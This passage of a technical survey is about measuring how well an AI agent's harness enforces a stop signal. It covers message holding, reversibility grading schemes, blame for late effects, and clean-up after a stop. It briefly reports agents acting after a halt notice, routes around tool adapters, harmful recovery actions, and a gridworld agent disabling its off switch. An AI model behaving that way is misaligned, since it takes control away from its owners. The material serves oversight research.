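| No protection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly classified | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

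Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not get its zero by blocking mail in general.

Saga compensation leaked because it cannot hold a message back, and checkpoint and replay did because it reruns steps and can send the same message again. The duplicate effects in UndoBench have a similar cause. Wang and colleagues found them in 53 per cent of trials when an agent simply retried.

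For any given reason to abort, each method leaked either every time or never, so the totals depend on which reasons the experimenters chose. If all 500 trials had been vetoes, saga compensation would never have leaked. Its 80 per cent leak rate shows that sagas are vulnerable to most of these failures, but does not predict how often they would leak in everyday use.

Two older methods also leaked nothing. One splits each tool's work into steps to reserve, confirm and cancel, and the other combines locks with a log of pending changes. They needed more code for each tool, about 50 and 30 lines respectively, compared with 17 for Atomix. Holding the message prevented the leaks in all three, and Atomix's advantage over the other two in this test was mainly convenience.

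Scoring only task success could easily have missed the leaks. In a separate test on 30 simulated retail tasks, where each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of going wrong, Atomix finished 17 tasks cleanly, compared with 16 for checkpoint and replay. The two scored almost the same, although checkpoint and replay had let through 200 unwanted messages in the sending experiment.

### From an abort to an owner's stop

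None of the five reasons to abort was a person pressing Stop, so applying the result to stop signals is an inference. The inference is reasonable if the harness turns the stop signal into an abort, because Atomix discards held emails whatever the reason for the abort. The timeout is the closest of the five, since it also cuts the work short. Mohammadi and colleagues do not list an operator's stop among the events that trigger an abort, so a developer would have to add it.

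*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes a gate that discards a cancelled run's held effects and refuses later ones. In tests on six agent frameworks, the gate blocked every late effect, provided that the effects had to pass through it. Obedience would still need its own score, because the gate would also block any emails that a disobedient agent tried to send after the stop.

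How much a stop can prevent also depends on how much work shares a transaction. Suppose an agent writes 20 payment reminders with the wrong amounts over ten minutes. If they all belong to one transaction, none goes out until the last is ready, and the owner has almost ten minutes to notice the mistake. If each reminder has its own transaction, the first leaves within seconds, and a stop after five minutes is too late for about ten of them. A larger transaction gives the owner a longer undo window, but it also delays messages that may be urgent. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping one phase of an agent's work, more than a single call but less than a long job.

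An owner might instead kill the whole program. Mohammadi and colleagues simulated this with a database tool, killing the program at four points, 50 times each. The change never happened if the program was killed before making it, stayed if the program was killed afterwards, and was never made twice. They count the missing changes as lost effects, but to an owner who wants the agent stopped, an unsent email is a success. However, killing the program also ends its clean-up, as it does with a saga. These were small tests of one component, and they did not involve email.

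### Ways an email can still get out

Atomix controls only the calls that go through its adapters. An agent with access to a command line may be able to send email from there, and an adapter on the usual email tool would not catch it. The agent in the PocketOS case could have used the stray key to bypass an adapter in the same way.

Atomix also depends on correct adapters. In the sending experiment, it leaked 300 messages when the email tool had the wrong class, because it never held them. In a separate test of adapter mistakes, a wrong class let through 17 irreversible effects in 200 trials. An adapter can also define the affected resource too narrowly, for instance by covering a hotel booking's price but not its dates. This mistake led to conflicting changes in 66 of 200 trials. Defining the resource too broadly caused no such errors and only made agents wait for one another more often.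 Developers who are unsure how to define a resource can therefore choose the broader definition, though they may still disagree about which class a tool belongs in.

If a transaction contains several held emails, Atomix releases them one after another. If the mail server goes down after the first email, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out and what failed. *Beyond Memory* (2026) explains that software on the agent's side can't rule out partial sending because it can't make an irreversible action and a change in an unrelated remote system happen as a single event.

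The experiments did not cover a stop during the release, which is a harder case. Suppose the owner presses Stop when 12 of the 20 reminders have gone out. If Atomix finishes the release, the other eight become post-stop effects, and halt completeness by a simple count is zero. If it checks for a stop before each email and discards the remaining eight, halt completeness is 100 per cent. Neither figure counts the 12 customers who have already received a wrong reminder.

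It may also be unclear whether an email went out, because the mail server can accept a message and then lose its connection before confirming. Atomix's guarantee does not cover a message that leaves before the adapter has recorded it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes that an effect whose outcome is uncertain should keep counting against an agent's budget. A grader could be similarly cautious and count the email as sent until the mail server's records show that it was not.

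### Cordon checks the whole task before releasing anything

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than STRATUS, describes a similar system. Cordon holds outgoing messages in an "outbox" and makes file changes in a separate copy of the workspace, then discards both if the task aborts. Atomix would have to reverse any file changes it had classed as reversible, whereas Cordon would not have applied them to the real files.

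Cordon also checks the combined effect of a task's steps. For example, an agent investigating an outage may read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log, and prepare a Slack message from the summary. Each step looks normal, but together they could disclose the key. Cordon records which results went into each message, so it can block this one before release. Atomix would need a developer to supply such a check.

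In 45 test workflows, an agent without protection carried out the harmful action every time. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of the actions in advance, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, such as leaked secrets and mass deletions, so it would probably do less well on unfamiliar risks. Like Atomix, Cordon intervened because of its own rules, without an operator pressing Stop.

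Killing Cordon does not empty the outbox. Messages that were waiting before a crash are still waiting after a restart, which is useful if the crash was an accident. But if an owner kills the program to stop an email, the email could still go out the next morning, after someone restarts the program and the task passes its checks. To prevent this, the owner also has to abort the task or cancel the message.

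The outbox could help with scoring because it records whether each message is pending, released or cancelled. Without a control run, a grader can count the messages that were pending at the stop signal and then cancelled as effects that the stop prevented. That count is only a minimum. If the agent had prepared 8 of its 20 reminders when the owner pressed Stop, the outbox would contain 8 cancelled messages, and only a control run would show that the agent was going to prepare the other 12.

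## Reversibility Classes and POLAR: grading tool calls by whether they can be undone

Cordon's outbox records which messages left after a stop signal, but not whether their effects can be undone. A grader needs a separate label or number for that, and a wrong one can do harm. Atomix leaked 300 messages when its email tool had the wrong class. Two schemes from autumn 2026 grade reversibility. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five ordered "Reversibility Classes", and POLAR, by Kang and colleagues, scores each call from 0 to 1.

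### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or spend from a budget approved in advance |
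| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never act alone |

R1, R2 and R4 correspond to restorable, compensable and irreversible effects. R3 covers cases in between, along with any change to access rights, credentials, availability or the physical world. In Gmail, archiving a message would be R1. Permanently deleting it would be R3 in an organisation's account, where an administrator may be able to restore it, and R4 in a personal account. The PocketOS deletion looked like R4 for two days but turned out to be R3, because only Railway could retrieve the data.

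Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for R1. A version history or saved copy must contain the earlier state in full. The principal (the person or program whose ability to restore that state is in question) must already be authorized to restore it without anyone else's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an agent changes a price in an online shop from €40 to €4, the shop's records may hold the old price and the agent may be able to restore it, but the third condition fails once a customer has bought the product for €4.

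A stop signal can change whether the second condition is met. If the owner revokes the agent's credential, the agent can no longer correct the price, but the owner still can. A grader who treats the agent as the principal would therefore score a firm stop as worse than a weak one. Graders should instead assess what the owner can recover.

The classes also describe calls that succeed as requested. If someone kills a command halfway through moving a folder, the command's class is a poor guide to the files it leaves behind.

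### One tool, several classes

The same tool can fall into different classes depending on how the agent calls it. For example, a call to a file editor drops to R0 if it asks only for a preview that changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi lower the class only for narrowly defined forms of a call. A database command that begins with SELECT, which normally only reads data, does not automatically get a lower class, because a query can run functions that change data. Their classifier assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise.

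Saving a copy beforehand can also lower a call's class. If the software around the agent saves a private file before each edit, the edit becomes R1. If the save fails, the call goes back to its original class. A backup cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

A call's class can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page is normally R0, but the request can carry private data to whoever runs the site. An optional guard therefore reclassifies any call that can send data out as R4 once the agent has read data in the same session, unless every destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions for the agent. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have paused all 29 of these actions, compared with 18 for a rule that paused every write. All 11 extra pauses came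 from treating web fetches as possible leaks. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

The classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 rule checks, but Waghmare and Sufi derived those answers from the rules. The checks therefore show that the software follows its rules but don't test whether the rules are right.

### A register of 536 tools, and a review that often disagreed

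Waghmare and Sufi drafted a register that assigns a class to 536 tools from 20 servers built on the Model Context Protocol. It puts 115 of them, or 21.5 per cent, in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148, leaving two payment tools unrated for lack of evidence.

| Class in the register | Tools in the register | Tools rated in the review | Same class | Rated harder to undo | Rated easier to undo |
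|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 18 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 536 | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the register, 67 were higher (harder to undo) and 6 were lower. Waghmare and Sufi warn against reading this as an accuracy rate or as agreement between independent people. An AI system proposed 139 of the ratings, and Sufi, a co-author, approved them in batches. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong. It put a browser search tool in R0 even though the tool could also write its results to a file.

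The disagreements cluster in the middle classes. In R0 and R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with 17 of 80 in the three classes between them. The review sampled those middle classes heavily, but most tools in the register are in R0 or R4, so about three quarters of all labels would match if each class's rate held across the register.

R1 had the worst result, with 30 of 31 tools rated harder to undo. Its conditions are so strict that a single outside observer disqualifies a tool. Waghmare and Sufi's rules ignore incidental notifications, such as the automatic email a project tracker might send when an agent renames a task. A reviewer who counts that email as outside observation will choose a higher class. Ratings also differed over who would perform the recovery and whether to allow for a possible failure.

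This affects a score more when the classes are further apart. Fifteen of the R1 tools moved only to R2, which might lower a stop's score very little if the effect is easy to compensate for. Five moved to R4, so the same late effect would count as fully recoverable under one label and permanent under the other.

Tool makers' own descriptions are not a reliable substitute. The Model Context Protocol lets them attach hints about whether a tool is read-only, whether it is destructive, and whether it interacts with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes for 481 tools, and 118 of the results differed from the register. The hints cannot express compensation, so no tool was classed as R2. Ten tools in the register's R4 class had hints marking them as read-only.

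### Undo after someone else has changed the data

The claim behind an R1 label can be tested. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, and in some tests a simulated colleague edited it afterward. They tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. The first restores the whole saved file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved, agent-edited and current versions and tries to remove only the agent's change. Each result in the table was the same for all four versions of the file.

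| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original file returns | Original file returns | Original file returns |
| In a separate paragraph | Colleague's edit is lost | No undo, and both edits stay | Agent's edit goes and the colleague's stays |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit is lost | No undo, and the current text stays | No undo, and the current text stays |

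Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight tests that included such work. Each time, the file ended up exactly as it was before the agent touched it, so a grader who checked only for that would have recorded eight perfect undos. A test on a private copy, like GoEx's container test, also can't detect this kind of loss, because nobody else is working on the copy.

The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, another user added a row, and deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. Even with no other user involved, deleting a table that numbered its rows automatically left behind an empty internal table that had not been there before. This residue is harmless in most settings, but it makes the action compensable rather than strictly restorable.

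Two more unexpected results came from Git. A "soft reset" exactly undid an ordinary commit (a saved version). When the agent had committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, however, the same reset restored the files but not the markers that record a merge in progress. The register had put the commit tool in R1 without an exception for this case. In the second case, a colleague had committed after the agent, so an instruction to go back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. The colleague's file survived on disk.

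An undo window can therefore close well before any deadline set by a service, because other people keep working. Restoring a whole file may work perfectly at noon, right after the stop, but by five it may destroy the work others did that afternoon. The grader should record when the undo ran and check separately that later changes survived.

A guard can at least prevent the damage. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime built at Amazon whose formal model of a file edit includes a guard that allows the undo only if the file still contains what the agent wrote. Blocking the undo protects the colleague but leaves the agent's mistake for a person to fix, so it moves the effect from R1 towards R3.

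Recovery can also depend on details that a tool's name doesn't indicate. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a formatted editor. The browsers ran under different conditions, so these results don't rank them fairly. All these tests used small invented files and let only one party write at a time. They show that particular undo methods can fail, but not how often they do in real use.

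### How POLAR calculates recoverability

POLAR checks a tool call before it runs. For each tool that changes something, a human curator has written down what could reverse the effect, choosing among five relations. The relation determines the call's recoverability φ.

| Relation | Meaning | Example | φ for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁, inverse | Another tool exactly reverses the effect | One tool switches a setting on and another switches it off | w |
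| T₂, bounded reversibility | The effect is reversible while a stated condition holds | Changing the bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T₃, compensation | Another tool repairs the effect at a known cost | Changing flights, with a price difference to change back | w × (1 − loss) |
| T₄, consumption | The action uses up something that nobody can replace | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
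| T₅, external side effect | The action sends something outside the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

The weight w, which is above 0 and at most 1, expresses the curator's confidence in the entry. The loss, from 0 up to but not including 1, represents what the compensation fails to recover, such as a fee. Kang and colleagues then score a sequence of steps by its weakest one:

φ(sequence) = min(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ)

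In the version they tested, POLAR refuses a call if it finds no complete way back, or if the way back scores below 0.80.

As an example, take an agent that adds a suitcase to a customer's reservation and then moves the customer to a later flight. The curator has given the suitcase a w of 0.99, on condition that the reservation still exists, and it does. For the flight change, w is 0.95 and the loss is 0.10, because changing back would cost some money. The two steps score

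φ₁ = 0.99 and φ₂ = 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855

so the sequence scores 0.855, and POLAR allows it. If the curator had judged the loss to be 0.20, the flight change would score 0.76 and POLAR would refuse it. If the second step emailed a certificate instead, the sequence would score 0, however easy the suitcase was to remove.

The rule suits a gate, since one permanent mistake can justify holding back a whole plan. But it discards information a grader might want, because ten flight changes would score the same 0.855 as one. Scoring a stop requires a separate choice between taking the worst effect and adding the effects up.

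T₂ is especially useful for late effects because an undo window can serve as its condition. While a bank transfer is pending, its φ might be 0.99. Once the bank sends it, the condition fails and φ falls to 0, unless the curator has also recorded a form of compensation. Kang and colleagues check the condition against the state before the call. A grader would need to check it again when the stop arrives, and perhaps again when the owner first learns what happened.

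### Two meanings inside one number

Multiplying by w mixes the curator's confidence with the share of the effect that someone can recover. A score of 0.80 could describe an exact undo that the curator is 80 per cent sure about, or a refund that certainly works but returns only 80 per cent of the money. The grader can resolve the doubt about the undo by running it, but no test will recover the missing money. For scoring a stop, it would be better to keep confidence and recovery separate and use φ only for the share recovered.

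The score is also coarse, despite its three decimal places. Among 979 plans that POLAR approved, Kang and colleagues found only four values: 1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810. Each comes from a curator's settings for a type of tool, not from measuring the particular case.

A score of 0 can also mean two things. POLAR refuses a call if the curator has recorded it as irreversible or if it finds no recorded way to undo it. Of 1,745 refusals, 52 per cent were for lack of a recorded way to undo the call, and almost all the rest were for external side effects. Treating the unknown as irreversible is sensible before an action, when waiting does little harm. After a stop, it would overstate the damage. The PocketOS deletion would have scored 0 because the agent had no tool that could reverse it, yet Railway restored the data.

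Even a high score only predicts that recovery would work, because POLAR assembles the undo steps without running them. Kang and colleagues do not present it as proof. A curator who knew about Git's soft reset but not about interrupted merges could reasonably but wrongly classify a commit as exactly reversible.

### POLAR's effect on ordinary tasks

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on the same customer-service tasks as the SagaLLM adaptation. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company, one more than the adaptation did. On the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest models scored lower. On the retailer tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell by 0.24.

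As with the adaptation, a better task score does not mean that POLAR prevented harm. At the retailer, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which a customer may well have asked for. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so we don't know how many, if any, were harmful.

It is also doubtful that the gains came from grading reversibility. Kang and colleagues tested a version of POLAR that could use only exact inverses. The airline's tools have none, so this version refused almost every change. It improved Qwen3-8B's airline score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, a difference well within the margin of error. A weak agent may do better on these tasks simply by changing less. Neither result is evidence for or against φ as a way of describing effects after a stop.

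### Ordered classes compared with hand-set numbers

Reversibility Classes rank R4 as worse than R2 but don't specify how much worse, so it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Averaging the class numbers treats the gaps between classes as equal, which the scheme doesn't establish. Suppose one agent leaves two R2 effects after a stop, and another leaves one R0 and one R4. Both average 2, even though the first may have caused two small refund fees and the second may have sent a list of patients to a stranger.

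Adding more classes doesn't help. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts financial agents' actions into twelve classes by both reversibility and consequence. A temporary hold on a payment is "partially reversible", and releasing a wire transfer is irreversible. The last class, creating further agents, is "amplifying", which describes how far the harm could spread, not how hard it is to undo. The scheme also counts deploying software to production as irreversible, although a blue/green deployment can often switch back to the old version at once.

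POLAR supplies the missing distances, but a curator has to enter them by hand. Varying the loss values around the chosen settings changed Qwen3-8B's task score by at most 0.053, which is mildly reassuring about the gate. Changing the cut-off had a much larger effect. Kang and colleagues examined logged airline decisions for which POLAR had candidate calls to consider. At least one candidate passed in every decision when the cut-off was 0.50, in 37 per cent at 0.80, and in 18 per cent at 0.85. A published score that uses such numbers should therefore include them, so that readers can substitute their own.

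Both schemes need a person to judge each tool. Eisenach and colleagues instead derive the label from the kinds of effect that a tool's code can have, such as writing a file or sending a web request. Each kind of effect has an undo level, and the tool gets the lowest level among them. Developers can declare a tool less reversible than this, but if they declare it more reversible, the runtime won't start. This prevents labels that overstate how reversible a tool is, but it makes some labels too strict. For example, a tool that can both edit and upload files gets the lowest level even when a particular call only edits. Someone still has to set the level for each kind of effect.

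The schemes disagree about how to grade an email. Waghmare and Sufi put intended delivery to an outsider in R4, and POLAR gives it 0. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. An email sent after the stop signal could therefore score anywhere from 0 to nearly 1, depending on the scheme. The disagreement is mostly about which effect to grade, because a correction can fix a mistaken belief but can't undo a disclosure. A grader can grade these two effects separately instead of choosing a single class for "email".

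### How often agents take irreversible actions

The share of tools that are irreversible is very different from the share of calls that are. The best available estimate for calls comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API and found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible.

| What the researchers counted | Share |
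|---|---|
| Tools in Waghmare and Sufi's register that are in R4 | 21.5 per cent |
| Tool calls on Anthropic's API that appeared irreversible | 0.8 per cent |

The first figure is about 27 times the second. Much of the gap is probably because agents constantly read and edit files but only occasionally send things to outsiders. Some of it may be because the two groups applied different tests. Anthropic had its model Claude assign the labels, and the researchers could not reconstruct how separate calls combined into longer sequences or tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where many changes are easy to reverse. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents now do a wider range of work.

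*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 published tools by whether they read, reason or act. Tools that act made up 36.0 per cent of those published, close to the 38 per cent of Waghmare and Sufi's register that lies outside R0. They made up 64.8 per cent of downloads, which suggests that developers favour tools that change things. However, Stein counts each package download as a use of every tool in the package, including tools that no agent ever runs, so the download figures don't measure actual calls. Acting also includes editing a file, so these figures can't be used to estimate irreversibility, which Stein lists as a possible category for future work.

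A forecast of how many irreversible actions an agent will take can be wrong if it is based on the agent's tools rather than its calls. Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio ρ as the share of its available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. They conclude that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that can't be exactly undone. If two of an agent's ten tools make changes that can't be exactly undone, ρ is 0.8, and a run of 100 calls should contain at least 20 such changes on average. But if the agent makes 99 searches and sends one email, it makes only one. The conclusion holds only if those tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's calls as they do of its available tools.

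Irreversible calls are rare enough that a stop test may not record any. The agents in Munirathinam's health check issued about 100 commands after the halt notice, across 40 runs. If those had been typical calls from Anthropic's sample, we would expect fewer than one to be irreversible. Even a much larger test could finish without a permanent effect, and two harnesses with very different weaknesses would then get the same clean result.

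Calls made around a real stop may not be typical either. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code, its coding agent, interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing context or corrections, and another 17 per cent of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these stops probably had little to do with preventing damage. But when an owner stops an agent that is deleting the wrong emails, the next call is likely to be another deletion. To test how well a stop works in that situation, a designer has to put irreversible steps into the task on purpose, so the resulting failure rate will not show how often such failures happen in everyday use.

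## Deciding which late effects count and how much each weighs

A test that includes steps worth preventing may record several late effects after a single stop signal. Before adding them up, a grader must decide which ones count, which part of the system is responsible for each, and how bad each one is.

### Three ways an effect can arrive late

The small company's agent from the earlier example emails payment reminders and deletes old invoices. After the owner presses Stop, three things happen. The mail service delivers a reminder it had accepted a second earlier. A delete command that was already running removes another 30 invoices. The harness then starts a new call, which sends a reminder to one more customer.

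Leaving the accepted reminder out of the record would give the owner no reason to choose a mail service that allows cancellation, or to hold messages as Atomix does. Either choice could have kept the customer from receiving a wrong reminder after the owner said stop. There is still a case for counting only the new call, because only that action began after the stop. Khan's rule would at least leave out the accepted reminder, since it treats an effect as executed once the tool can no longer revoke it alone, for example when it hands over an email for delivery. This is fair to an agent framework, which can't recall the email after that.

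It is better to record all three effects and attribute them to different components, matching each effect to the component that someone should repair. This attribution does not imply legal liability.

| State of the action at the stop | Example | Usual charge | When the charge changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet begun | The new reminder | The model, if it had received the stop and still asked for the call, together with the harness that ran it | The harness alone, if it never passed on the stop |
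| In flight | The delete command | The harness, which could have killed the command | The tool, if it offers no way to interrupt its work |
| Accepted by a service | The delivered reminder | The service, if it offers no cancellation | The harness, if it could have cancelled and didn't try |

Khan's tests support attributing in-flight actions to the harness, because the late effects occurred in short scripts with no language model. In all five Python frameworks tested, a tool running on a separate worker thread completed its effect after the cancellation had reached the caller. In three of them, Khan also tested a tool written so that Python could interrupt it, and its effect did not happen. In the JavaScript version of one framework, even that kind of tool finished. Whether an action can be stopped may therefore depend on a programming detail that the owner never sees.

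A model can also cause an effect without being at fault for it. Khan had real models work in a framework that pauses for human approval. If a model requested two actions in one reply and only one needed approval, the framework ran the other while the person was still deciding. This happened every time a model made such a combined request, in 215 of 1,200 runs. The model's request was a necessary cause, but the effect should count against the framework, since nothing told the model to make its requests separately.

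A grader can check whether a component is to blame for a late effect by changing that component alone and repeating the test. Li (2026) did this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* for duplicate actions, such as charging a customer twice after a request times out. The 25,930 runs covered nine models, three commercial-grade harnesses and two versions of the services' rules. When a look-up could show what had happened, the leading models duplicated a completed request in 0.5 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent for weaker models. The choice of model accounted for 53 per cent of the variation that the experiment could explain.

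The leading models did much worse when the timed-out request was still on its way. They looked it up, found nothing and sent it again, and both copies took effect in 56 per cent of runs. For faults that a look-up could not resolve, the services' rules accounted for 81 per cent of the explained variation. Duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent when every request could carry a key that let the service recognise repeats.

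The harness made little difference in Li's experiment but caused the entire problem in Khan's cancellation tests. A grader therefore has to decide how much late effects count against the agent separately for each type of failure.

Timestamps can also mislead, because an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out, as Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay*. Shah's software changes one step of a recorded run, reruns everything after it, and measures how the range of outcomes shifts. This could show that a late deletion depended on a plan the model made ten minutes before the stop. Asking another model to read the log and identify the responsible step is a poor substitute, since the best such method found the right step about 14 per cent of the time on one benchmark.

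Some effects will still have several responsible parties. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a table with a number from 0 to 1 for each party, harmful event and kind of responsibility. A grader who borrows this idea should make the shares for each effect add up to 1. Otherwise a reminder attributed fully to both the model and the harness would count twice.

### Whether a stopped agent may clean up

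Undoing a late effect requires another action after the stop. The halt notice in Munirathinam's health check is based on a standard called the Recuse Signal. The standard permits the minimal step needed to leave the system in a safe state, but the health check permitted no further command. An agent that closed a half-written file could therefore follow the standard and still fail the test.

The main argument for letting the agent clean up is speed. The agent already has access to the accounts and a record of what it did, and some undo windows last only seconds. Freezing can also leave things in a worse state than undoing the work or finishing it, as with the half-booked trip.

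But the owner may have pressed Stop because the agent was misjudging the situation, and the same misjudgement can make the clean-up go wrong. Almost any action can also be described as clean-up. An outside observer can't distinguish an agent that deletes a folder to "restore order" from one that has ignored the stop.

*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) provides some evidence about the risk from recorded runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for shopping, email, payments and similar tasks. Some of the short programs the agents wrote failed after making part of their changes, and the agents then tried to carry on. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 included a harmful action during the recovery. Adjusted for how the cases were sampled, the rate was 24.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 15.6 to 34.4).

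Twenty of the 30 agents repeated something they had already done. Four destroyed data unrelated to the task, for instance by emptying a shopping cart the user had filled earlier. The other six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. None had repaired the harm by the end of the run.

These agents were trying to finish their tasks, so the figure is only indirect evidence about clean-up after a stop. Nearly all the confirmed cases involved the shopping app, and more than half came from one small model, gpt-oss-20b. Current leading models may do better. Still, the agents went wrong in the situation that a stop creates, where some changes have been made and others have not. Trofimov and Novikov recommend limiting what a recovery may change, and add that knowing what a failed program touched does not give an agent permission to change it again.

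A grader can test whether clean-up helps by comparing runs with and without it. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) starts two continuations from the same saved state, one with a recovery step and one without. A rescue is when recovery turns failure into success, and a harm is the reverse. The average effect of recovery is the rescue rate minus the harm rate. If clean-up rescues 30 of 100 stopped runs and harms 10, its net effect is 20 percentage points. Counting only successful runs would overstate its benefit, because some would have succeeded without it.

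The owner can also give the job to a separate system. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues built one in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026). It takes over once the main agent has detected harm, generates several recovery plans and ranks them with a model trained on 1,130 human comparisons. In 50 test scenarios, people preferred its recoveries to an ordinary agent's by 120 Elo points, which on the usual scale means choosing them about two times in three. The people whose judgements trained the ranking model tended to favour quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones, which fits the idea of a minimal step.

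A separate program with its own limited credential doesn't depend on the stopped model's judgement, but it needs an accurate record of what happened. A person can judge unusual cases better than the program or the model, but may arrive too late to undo the action.

Any of these options can fail if the clean-up program checks too early. For example, it might look for a wrong payment, find none and close the case, and the bank might then process the request a minute later. Li proved that without a known maximum delay, an agent that relies only on look-ups cannot both complete every task and rule out duplicate requests. A clean-up program faces the same uncertainty, so it should keep watching any request whose outcome is unknown.

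After a stop, the safest default is for the agent to take only steps the owner approved in advance, such as closing a file, and to leave any other clean-up to a separate program or a person. The grader can then record clean-up in its own column. Any action by the agent beyond the approved steps counts as disobedience, even if it helps. A successful undo reduces what remains of the original effect, and the grader records any damage the undo causes as a new effect.

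### Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent did nothing

Files, inboxes and bank balances keep changing after a stop signal, whatever the agent does. To identify the changes the agent caused, the grader needs a baseline, a description of what would have happened otherwise. Research on side effects in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting rewards, has closely examined how to choose a baseline.

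Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to avoid unnecessary damage without a list of everything they might damage. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

total reward = task reward − β × d(s; s′)

Here s is the current state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the first falls short of the second, and β sets how much that matters. Their measure, relative reachability, is

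d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) describes how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it can't. In another version each step costs a little, so with a discount of 0.99 a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. The formula thus averages the options that the agent has lost compared with the baseline, and ignores any it has gained.

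Suppose a room holds two vases, and each can be intact or broken, which gives four possible states. If both are intact, the agent can reach all four, since it can always break a vase. After breaking one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. After breaking both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.75. A simpler measure that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline gives 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other.

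Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares.

| Baseline | What it represents | Result with relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent took sushi off a conveyor belt to keep a customer from eating it |
| Inaction | The world now, if the agent had done nothing since the beginning | In three of four versions, the agent saved a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to break |
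| Stepwise inaction | The world now, if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent avoided both mistakes |

In a third gridworld, an agent had to push a box out of its way. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer path that left the box movable, while with the simpler measure it pushed the box into a corner, where it could not be moved again. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under versions of relative reachability that penalised only lost options, but left it alone under versions that penalised any difference. Grading a finished run with such a measure doesn't give the agent an incentive to disable the switch, but training agents to earn good grades might.

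A grader can adapt the inaction baseline by starting it at the stop signal. The baseline is then how the world would look if the agent had done nothing from that moment on. Krakovna and colleagues designed their measure for training agents and did not use it to grade stops. For the agent with the invoices, the grader could compare four versions of the following hour.

| What happens after the stop | Reminders delivered | Invoices deleted |
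|---|---|---|
| Everything halts, including outside services | 0 | 0 |
| Services finish what they had accepted | 1 | 0 |
| Running commands finish as well | 1 | 30 |
| The actual outcome | 2 | 30 |

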